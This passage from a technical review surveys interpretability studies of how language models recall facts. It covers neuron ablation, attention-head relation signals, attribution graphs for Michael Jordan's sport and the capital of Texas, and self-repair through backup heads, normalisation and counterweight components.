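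The models could also still recall some facts after losing 3,000 neurons, and in most relations these facts were more frequent in training than the ones the models could no longer recall. Liu and colleagues estimated each fact's frequency by searching Dolma, an open collection of text with three trillion tokens, for documents that mention both the subject and the answer. The difference in frequency was statistically significant in the larger model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11).

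### Shared neurons and interference

Two random sets of 3,000 neurons would have about 11 in common. In the smaller model, the sets for a person's father and mother share 2,053, perhaps because many of the same people appear in both relations. The sets for occupations and for athletes' playing positions share 297.

Removing neurons that relations share can hurt accuracy on one relation more than on another. In both models, removing the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly reduced accuracy on playing positions, but removing the neurons for playing positions did not greatly reduce accuracy on sports. The model may need to work out the sport before it can name the position. Removing the neurons for constellations also hurt accuracy on landmarks' continents, although these relations are less obviously connected.

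Removing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another, an effect Liu and colleagues call interference. In the smaller model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers rose when they switched off the neurons for any of five other relations. A simple explanation is that contributions to the answer add together, so if a group of neurons raises a competing answer, removing it helps the right one. Small gains are weak evidence, however, because each relation had only 50 test questions, and one more correct answer adds 2 percentage points. The effects also differed between the models. Removing the neurons for landmarks' countries improved accuracy on continents in the smaller model and reduced it in the larger one.

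### Reading the relation from attention heads

Attention heads also carry information about the relation. Popovič and Färber gave the model a sentence with both entities blanked out and had it write the completed sentence. They used the same average-precision score to choose 3,000 numbers per relation from the heads' outputs. After training on five examples of each of five relations, their classifier identified the correct relation about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% after training on one example of each.

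The relation was easier to identify from the heads' separate outputs than from the undivided attention state, with accuracies of 90% and 75% in Qwen3-4B.

When the classifier chose among 16 relations, its performance varied widely. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most examples of a relation and is usually right when it predicts that relation.

| Relation | Distinct answers in Wikidata | F1 score |
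|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 99.2% |
| Voice type | 96 | 90.7% |
| Crosses (as a bridge crosses a river) | 15,572 | 89.6% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76.1% |
| Member of | 79,764 | 64.1% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 40.7% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 39.8% |

Relations with fewer possible answers were generally easier to recognise, and the evidence for them came from fewer heads. Popovič and Färber measured how concentrated the evidence was by counting the heads needed to account for 95% of the contributions to the classifier's decision.

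One possible reason is that a head promoting the same few constellations on every such prompt writes nearly the same vector each time, so a classifier can rely on that head. Spouses' names have much less in common, so the classifier would have to combine weaker signals from many heads. Popovič and Färber suggest other explanations: broad relations may be harder for the model to identify, or several relations between the same two people may overlap in its vectors. Their correlations don't distinguish between these explanations. Wording also matters, since "crosses" has many possible answers but its example sentences are unusually similar. The number of heads includes only those the classifier needed, and the model may carry the same information in others.

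The constellation relation was also the one that lost 30 points of accuracy when only 50 neurons were deactivated. Liu and colleagues suspect that relations with fewer distinct answers depend on fewer critical neurons. If so, how well the model can still recall a fact after losing neurons depends partly on the fact's relation.

### Is a relation-driven answer a guess?

The answer is also easiest to guess when a relation has few possible answers. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) gives an example from BERT-base, an older model that fills in masked words. Given a sentence about religious affiliation with the subject removed, the model assigned "Christian" a probability of up to 90%.

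Newer models also answer questions about subjects that do not exist. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, wrote 3,000 questions about invented subjects and put them to four models with seven to eight billion parameters. One answer placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. The models were more likely to answer, instead of admitting ignorance, when a relation was close to linear, meaning that one formula approximately turns any subject's vector s into the answer's vector:

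answer ≈ W s + b

Across 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the rate of made-up answers was 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. The vector b is the same for every subject, so it could push the model towards typical answers even when the model has no information about the name. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that some relations may simply have more predictable answers. For real subjects, 80.9% of the models' 13,960 wrong answers were still of the right kind. Chughtai and colleagues attribute similar errors among Pythia's top answers to relation heads.

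*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall of scholarly references improves with model size and with how often a topic appears in the training data. Where recall is weakest, models fabricate references that follow a template.

Even so, a contribution that ignores the subject can be part of genuine recall. Bayes' rule splits the log-probability of an answer into two terms:

log P(answer | subject, relation) = log P(answer | relation) + log [P(subject | answer, relation) / P(subject | relation)]

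The first term reflects how common the answer is for the relation, and the second is the evidence from the subject. A model that knows every athlete's sport could still compute its answer by adding the two. The model is guessing if the second term is missing or rests on a superficial clue, such as the spelling of a name. Pythia's contributions may not match these terms exactly, but its top relation head alone would have given the wrong answer for Michael Jordan.

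### Recall, shortcuts and guesses inside the model

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested whether these cases look different inside GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They collected four kinds of prediction:

- Exact recall: a correct answer about a fairly well-known subject, among the model's top three for at least five phrasings of the prompt, with no shortcut that their filters could detect. An example is "Singapore" for "Thomas Ong is a citizen of".
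- Heuristics: an equally stable answer about an invented subject, which the model cannot have memorised. GPT-2 XL made "Serok Nuvrome" a citizen of Ukraine, apparently because of the name. It made "Balo Windhair" a citizen of Canada, an answer it also favours when "He" or "She" replaces the name.
- Guesswork: an answer of the right kind about an obscure subject, in the top three for only one phrasing.
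- Generic text: the next word of an ordinary Wikipedia sentence, where no fact is needed.

They then repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout on GPT-2 XL. The table shows the approximate fall in the predicted word's probability.

| Kind of prediction | Subject tokens blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | none | 20% |
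| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

Exact recall depends on the subject even more than the 60% figure from Geva and colleagues suggested. When the answer came from the wording of the prompt, blocking the subject made the prediction more likely.

In causal tracing, only exact recall had a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the final position mattered most, and for heuristics no position stood out. Saynova and colleagues propose that guesses get their probability from late MLP layers at the final position, which is also where Pythia's MLP layers promote answers of the requested kind.

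Saynova and colleagues mixed predictions from exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in equal parts. The average showed the familiar peak at the subject, even though two-thirds of the predictions came from groups that did not have that peak on their own.

Some of the contrast between the exact recall and heuristic groups may reflect how familiar the subject is or how confident the model is, rather than how the model reaches its answer. The exact recall group includes only correct answers about well-known subjects, while the heuristic group includes only invented names. Within the same group, low-probability predictions also depended more on the final position than high-probability ones.

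### What a correct answer can hide

Saynova and colleagues applied their filters to the 1,209 CounterFact predictions that GPT-2 XL gets right, the kind of sample on which the standard account of recall is based. A shortcut was available for 510 of them. Another 193 had no detectable shortcut but concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. Only 478, about 40%, looked like exact recall. The model may have known some of the facts for which a shortcut was available, so the filters can't establish that it used the shortcut. But a correct answer alone isn't enough to establish recall. Eight of the prompts contain "not", as in "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", where "French" is counted as correct.

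The same problem affects experiments on redundancy. In the invented Colosseum example, the relation part alone ranks Spain first. Suppose the prompt asks about the Alhambra, which is in Spain, and an experimenter disables every head that reads the subject. The model still answers "Spain" because of the relation part, but the experimenter could mistake this for an alternative path recovering the fact. Repeating the ablation with the Colosseum would expose the mistake, because the model would answer "Spain" there too.

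Liu and colleagues' neuron experiments lack this control. Without 50,000 neurons, the model was still 20% accurate on occupations. It might have memorised those facts well, or it might have given a common answer such as "actor" that is right for many people. Their frequency counts can't distinguish these explanations, because common answers also appear alongside more subjects in the training data. Testing the same model on invented people would show which occupations it names by default, and correct answers other than those defaults could then be counted as recalled facts.

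## Attribution graphs for Michael Jordan's sport and the capital of Texas

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to graph the steps that lead from the words of the prompt to the components that produce the answer. Neither ablation nor direct logit attribution traces these steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the new method and tries it on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

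### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, as the Pythia neuron did to baseball players and "External Links". Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. The transcoder consists of features, artificial neurons that are inactive most of the time. Training penalises feature activity as well as inaccuracy, so few features respond to any one token, on average 88 out of 10 million in the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes.

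When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. With these changes, the modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

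With these values fixed, the direct effect of one feature, s, on another, t, is a simple product:

edge from s to t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the activity of s, and w_st is the combined strength of all direct connections between s and t, including those through attention heads. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active only if this sum exceeds a threshold. A logit's input is also the sum of its incoming edges, but a logit has no threshold. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph and group related features by hand. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

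Because of the threshold, removing an input can reduce a feature's activity by more than the input contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting "Austin" has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from Texas features, 2 from features for naming a capital and 1 from Dallas features, so its activity is 6. Removing the Dallas input lowers its activity to 5, but removing the Texas input leaves a total of 3, which is below the threshold, so its activity drops to 0.

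### Two routes to "basketball"

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at a probability of 65%. Chughtai and colleagues had studied the same prompt head by head in Pythia-2.8b. In the graph from Ameisen and colleagues, two main routes lead to the answer:

- From the name, features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activate features related to basketball. These raise the logit of "basketball" and lower the logit of "football".
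- From "plays" and "sport", features for sport activate features that promote naming a sport. These raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports.

The routes' contributions add up at the logits. Much as in Pythia, the relation favours sports over other words, and the name selects the sport. The name raises the logit for "basketball" and also lowers the one for "football".

The name features and the sport features also have direct edges to "basketball". These edges represent attention heads that carry a feature's output to the final position, where it raises the logit without further processing by an MLP layer. Studies of GPT-2 and Pythia differ on whether heads write the answer or only supply input to later MLP layers, and this graph contains both kinds of connection.

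The name route starts with a mix of features. The group for Michael Jordan includes a layer 1 feature that already responds to the two names together, features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings. One of these last features responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes a simpler version, in which a single "Michael Jordan" feature retrieves his sport and team from the weights, but the paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

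A layer 1 feature may stand for an operation that the model repeats many times, because cross-layer features can write to every later layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer give a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapses them into layer 1. A graph can therefore make a repeated contribution look like a single step, and suppressing one cross-layer feature can remove contributions from several layers at once.

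To test the two routes, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the answer's logit but had comparatively little effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the name route also had a large effect. They conclude that the routes run in parallel.

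The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. "Sport" comes after the name, so causal masking already prevents the "sport" features from changing anything at "Jordan". The experiment also kept the attention weights at their original values. In the models that Niwa and colleagues tested, the relation affected which heads attend to the subject. If "sport" directed attention to "Jordan" in this way, the graph would have no edge for that effect and the suppression test would not detect it.

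### From Dallas to Austin

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" involves two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model could look up one after the other, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features both feed into features that promote "Austin", so the subject and relation combine one step before the logits. The Dallas features also promote "Austin" through a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

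Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model, by setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made Haiku give completions that were not capitals. One route therefore makes the answer a capital and the other ties it to Texas, and Haiku can still meet one of these requirements when it has lost the other.

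They also replaced the state by taking the California features from the same prompt about Oakland, activating them in the Dallas prompt and inhibiting the Texas features. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Some substitutions with features that did not represent a US state needed a stronger injection.

If the shortcut from Dallas to Austin were enough to determine the answer, Haiku would still have output "Austin" after the Texas features were swapped for California ones. But the experimenters chose how strongly to activate the California features, so the shortcut may still contribute a good deal in an ordinary run. Inhibiting the Dallas features can't show how much, because both routes start there. A more direct test would be to suppress only the Texas features and record how much of Austin's logit remained.

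### The same question in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers study models they can run themselves. The open software *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) draws these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the Dallas question through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into the same groups as in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When the Texas neurons were suppressed, the model still named capitals, but of other states.

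Arora and colleagues multiplied the activity of a single neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. On most of the questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". None of these factors is negative, unlike the one that reversed Obama's neuron, so the result is better evidence that the model relies on the neuron in ordinary use. It also shows that a fact can seem to be missing when the model has lost only the signal for the right kind of answer, since a model that answers "Texas" has evidently still connected Dallas with its state.

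*ADAG* (2026), a later paper by Arora and colleagues, automates the grouping of neurons. The table shows Llama's answers to the Dallas question after the researchers steered four of the resulting groups.

| Neuron group steered | Austin | Texas | Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | 3.4% | 22.1% |
| "capital city first token" | 0.2% or less | 93.4% | 3.2% |
| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | 9.3% | 0.6% |
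| "state name bias" | 94.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Steering the "Dallas Texas" group also gave "Atlanta" a probability of 11.8%. "Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", in which case most of the probability that Austin lost went to other state capitals, as in Haiku. Austin was still the most likely answer, perhaps because other neurons carry enough information about Dallas or Texas, or because later layers compensated. The probabilities alone can't distinguish these explanations.

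The intermediate step also appears in similar questions that don't mention Dallas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes graphs for 100 such questions, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. An automatic procedure found a group of features for the state or country in 97 graphs, and human reviewers found such features in two of the remaining three. This shows that the model nearly always represents the middle step in these questions, but it doesn't show how much the answer depends on that step.

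*MicroLens* tested that dependence in Gemma-3-4B, using 25 questions about US cities and 30 about cities elsewhere that the model answered correctly. Its edit removes the old word's direction from the vector at one token and adds the new word's direction at four times the strength. An edit succeeds if the model names the new capital.

| What the edit exchanged | US cities | Cities elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
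| State or country, at the city's token | 92% | 98% |
| The city itself, at the city's token | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the last token | 8% at most | 22% at most |

Swapping the state worked more often than swapping the city, which suggests that the rest of the computation depends mainly on the state. The swap had to be made early enough and in the right place. "Texas" can also be read at the last token from layer 23, but replacing it with "California" there made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". By then, the model no longer uses the state at the last token to look up a capital.

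The city's token may matter so much because the Dallas prompt, unlike the Michael Jordan prompt, puts the question before the name. The model can therefore begin to combine the question and the name at "Dallas".

For cities outside the United States, the capital became readable at the last token in the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city's token redirected 98% of the answers. Either most of these answers depend on the country, or the strengthened edit overrides a direct link that would normally be sufficient. The order in which words become readable is therefore poor evidence of which route determines the answer.

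Gemma's mistakes resemble the results of steering. Most of its wrong answers gave the intermediate step instead of the final answer, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. In these cases, the push to name a capital may have been too weak, or the model may have failed to recall the second fact.

### What the graphs leave out

The basketball graph supports the additive account in one respect, because the routes from the name and from "sport" carry different information and both raise the right answer. The addition itself is not a discovery, because the edges into a logit would sum for any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues fixed every quantity that would have made the edges non-additive, except the features' thresholds.

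Fixing the attention weights also removes part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention went there because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". A graph of factual recall likewise shows what information attention brought from the subject, but not why the heads attended to the subject.

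Error nodes also hide parts of the computation. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error nodes. Haiku's transcoder has a higher reconstruction error than the smaller model's (21.7% against 11.5%). A route missing from a graph may therefore still exist in the model. The routes that appear are hypotheses about the original model, since the substitute model could reach the same output in a different way. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

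Dividing a model's computation into features can also make the model look more redundant than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Their "say a capital" group may likewise consist of many narrow features, each for slightly different contexts. If removing one of these features has little effect, that may be because the transcoder has split a single operation into many features.

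Each graph describes one prompt, and the published graphs were selected from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A 2025 review on the website Neuronpedia, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, calls the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model reached "Austin" for one prompt, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general.

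The suppression experiments in the two Anthropic papers also differ from removing a pathway. As with Obama's neuron, a negative value does more than remove what the group normally writes, so the answer may change even if removing the group alone would not have changed it. And because the attention weights stay fixed, later heads cannot compensate by attending to different tokens.

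## Removing attention layers and heads: how later parts make up the loss

Ordinary ablation lets later attention heads change their behavior in response, unlike the suppression experiments in Claude 3.5 Haiku. McGrath and colleagues used ordinary ablation on factual prompts to measure self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the removed part. Later studies traced this repair to particular heads and neurons.

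### One layer at a time

McGrath and colleagues gave a 32-layer Chinchilla model 1,209 CounterFact prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn by replacing its output at the final position with its outputs on other prompts. After each ablation, they measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit across the vocabulary.

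One would expect the loss to be at least as large as the layer's own contribution to that logit, because later layers would also lose an input they might need. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. To find out why, they computed every layer's contribution before and after each ablation and added up the changes:

compensatory effect = Σ (new contribution − old contribution), over all later attention and MLP layers

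If we ignore normalisation, the total effect of an ablation is its direct effect plus this compensatory effect. In an invented example, attention layer 18 adds 3 to the logit of "Italy", attention layer 20 adds 1 and the late MLP layers subtract 2. Ablating layer 18 has a direct effect of −3. If layer 20 then adds 2 and the MLP layers subtract only 1, the compensatory effect is +2, so the logit falls by 1.

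Later parts of the model restored about 70% of the logit lost when middle layers were ablated. Judging these layers by ablation alone would therefore underestimate their direct contributions by a factor of about three.

At layer 23, a linear fit between the direct and compensatory effects explained 92% of the variance between prompts, more than at any other layer. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored, so a model that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would score 100%.

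### Taking over and letting through

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones.

The other change was in the late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the leading token. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure, and the layers did less of it after an ablation. Lv and colleagues saw similar suppression of the correct capital in the last layer of GPT-2 small.

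A toy model shows that comparing direct and total effects cannot distinguish erasure from takeover. An early part adds x to the output, and a later part adds f. Under erasure, f always cancels the early part's contribution, so the output is always 0. Under takeover, f is 0 while the early part works and x when it is removed, so the output is always x. In both cases, removing the early part has a direct effect of −x and a total effect of 0. Measuring f in the intact model distinguishes the two cases, because f is −x under erasure and 0 under takeover.

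This distinction affects how we judge the early part's importance. Under takeover, the early part does work the answer needs, but ablation hides this because another part can do the same work. Under complete erasure, the early part's contribution never reaches the output, so direct logit attribution overstates its importance.

Takeover and reduced erasure also have different implications for how a model stores facts. An attention layer that takes over may be retrieving the fact from the subject a second time, which Mueller would call preemption. An MLP layer that suppresses the leading token less strongly need not contain any information about Honus Wagner. McGrath and colleagues suggest that such layers respond to the model's internal computations, in which case they may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt.

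For ablations at layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers, so the 92% figure mostly describes reduced suppression. Attention supplied a much larger part of the compensation for ablations in earlier layers. The experiments treated each attention layer as a unit, so they did not show which heads compensated or what those heads read.

The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain its self-repair. Wang and colleagues, who discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small, had suspected that dropout was responsible, since it could train some parts of a network to compensate when others are switched off.

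### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. For the head that contributes 0.5 but whose removal causes a drop of only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair is negative when removing a helpful head causes a larger drop than the head contributed, evidently because later components work less well without it.

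"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports the effects of ablating each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training text, and of similar tests on other Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. The results for each head are averaged over the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, because a head contributes much to only a small share of predictions. When many of the heads in later layers were ablated, the parts of the model after them made up for some of the loss (self-repair), but usually not all of it.

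Self-repair varies widely between tokens. Two heads in Pythia-410M, L22H11 and L20H6, showed self-repair on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from very little to more than the whole loss, in which case the model predicted the right token better without the head. Another head, L20H14, showed no clear relationship between its contribution to a token and how much removing it worsened the model's prediction.

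Even when later parts of the model make up 70% of the loss on average, the share can vary between facts. Removing an attention layer or head may barely affect the model's recall of one fact but change its answer for another.

### How normalisation repairs a logit

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. Pythia models run each layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after these heads. The repair must therefore come from the normalisation factor S, by which the model divides the final vector z.

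Let u be the direction of the right token, so that its logit is (u · z)/S. Removing a last-layer head changes z by Δh and S to S′:

new logit = (u · z + u · Δh)/S′

The old logit is (u · z)/S and the direct effect is (u · Δh)/S, so

new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + direct effect)

Without any repair, the new logit would be the old logit plus the direct effect. Subtracting this sum gives

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (old logit + direct effect)

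This rearranges a formula that Rushing and Nanda derive. The second factor is often much larger than the head's own contribution, so even a 2% fall in S can restore a noticeable share of that contribution.

The repair is positive only if S falls. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S fell in 91% of cases when the replacement came from other text, 99% under mean ablation, and 100% under zero ablation. This may be because the output of a head with a large contribution often points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector, so removing it shortens the vector.

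Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores an average of around 30% of a head's direct contribution across many layers. They regard this figure as a rough indication. The percentage can become extreme when the head's contribution is small, so they limited each token's value to between 0% and 100%. The 30% average could therefore partly reflect a minority of tokens on which normalisation restored more than the head had contributed.

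Normalisation multiplies the logits of all tokens by the same factor, apart from constants that some models add, so it doesn't change their order. A smaller S only raises the probability of whichever token already leads. If "Italy" is still first after an ablation, the remaining contributions or changes in later heads and MLP layers must have kept it there.

Experimenters can avoid this source of repair by holding S at its original value. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation, which tends to change the vector's length more than other ablations do.

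### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda traced reduced erasure in the MLP layers to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Together they add 0.3. If an experimenter removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

One experiment in Pythia-160M removed a head just before the last MLP layer and identified the neuron in that layer that most offset the loss. On many tokens, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit, but lowered it less once the head was removed. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so the layer's total effect alone would not have shown that the neuron was lowering it.

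A single neuron can account for a noticeable share of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest effect restored 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the tested cases, although its layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons responsible vary between prompts, so an experimenter cannot prevent this kind of repair by removing one fixed group. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also made small changes that largely cancelled out.

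### Finding backup heads by removing the primary ones first

Heads that take over are harder to find, because they may do little in the intact model. The best-studied examples come from sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the final position. Eight known backup heads do more of this copying when the name movers are removed.

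Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three name movers. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backup heads' direct contribution to that lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which shows that each group partly makes up for the loss of the other.

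To find such heads without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues tested each of the other 141 heads twice:

score = effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

The measure of an effect is how unevenly the removal changes the logits across the vocabulary, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A head scores zero if it is equally important in both conditions, and high if its importance has grown.

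The table shows how often each kind of ranking places a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based estimate from the intact model | 0.67 |
| Removing each head after the name movers are gone | 0.76 |
| Growth in effect between the two conditions | 0.94 |
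| Similarity of activity to the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |

Testing the heads after removing the name movers also gives high ranks to heads that were important from the start, so this test isn't enough on its own. The result also depends on which primary heads are removed. It fell to 0.40 when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the size of their effect. Holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the result to 0.98, so normalisation doesn't create the signal.

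The 0.94 somewhat overstates how well the method works. Wang and colleagues originally identified the backup heads by how their effects changed when the name movers were removed, which favors any method that looks for such changes. Also, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads. The last row of the table shows that the intact model also provides clues about which heads are backups, because the backups' activity rises and falls with that of the name movers.

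A separate test shows that the backup heads contribute to the repair. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the right name's lead fell by another 0.57. That drop is about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads do less while the name movers work because the name movers' output normally signals that the copying is done. When they gave the backups the input vectors that the name movers read, the backups started copying names. In GPT-2 medium, they also found a head that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. Such a signal would let several heads share a task without all of them repeating it.

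### Opposition in the undamaged model

Backup heads might switch on when the primary heads fail, or their output might always depend on how strongly the primary heads are working. An experiment that only removes components cannot show which is true, because it compares the model only with and without them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the signal instead. They asked four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came from facts collected by Meng and colleagues, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the attribute. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict.

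They set these core neurons to a series of values they call doses. A dose of λ = 1 is the neuron's normal activity on the statement, −1 is its activity on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict by swapping in that component's activity on the partner statement.

A component that switched on only after serious damage would contribute the same amount until the dose fell below some threshold. Most of the components changed steadily, approximately along a straight line:

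contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution at a dose of 0. If the slope γ is negative, the component supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the core signal gets weaker. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights.

For true statements, one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B changes the logit lead of "true" over "false" by −1.78 − 1.16λ, where λ is the strength of the core signal. The neuron lowers the lead by 2.94 logits in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 1.78 logits when the core signal is removed (λ = 0). An ablation experiment would count the 1.16-logit difference as repair, even though the neuron lowers the correct answer's lead in both cases.

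On this view, much apparent self-repair happens because later parts of the undamaged model already oppose a component, and this opposition decreases when the component is removed. Differences in dose may also explain some of the variation between prompts, since the dose produced by setting a component to zero or to its average depends on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, replacing one name mover's output with its average produced doses outside the natural range for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for another name mover.

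In the name-completion task, seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, all with negative slopes. Five of them were known backups. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that suppresses names the model is about to predict, and the next steepest was −0.13.

"Opposition" describes this suppressing head better than the backup heads. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the eight backups together already added 0.57 to the right name's lead before any damage, so as a group they do not oppose the right answer, though the name movers may limit how much they contribute.

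The straight lines are also weaker evidence against switching than they appear. They explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, in results at intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit. But slightly curved functions did better, and every point is an average over hundreds of statements. If a component switched on at a different dose for each statement, its average could still change smoothly.

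The share of counterweights may not be typical either, because the selection included only components whose output strongly raises or lowers words related to truth or falsity. For the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change. This need not conflict with the 30% estimate for single heads, because swapping one signal for another may shorten the vector less than removing a head's output does.

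Undamaged models also show evidence of opposition between layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of successive layers in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. For random vectors of the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity would almost always be within 0.05 of zero. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

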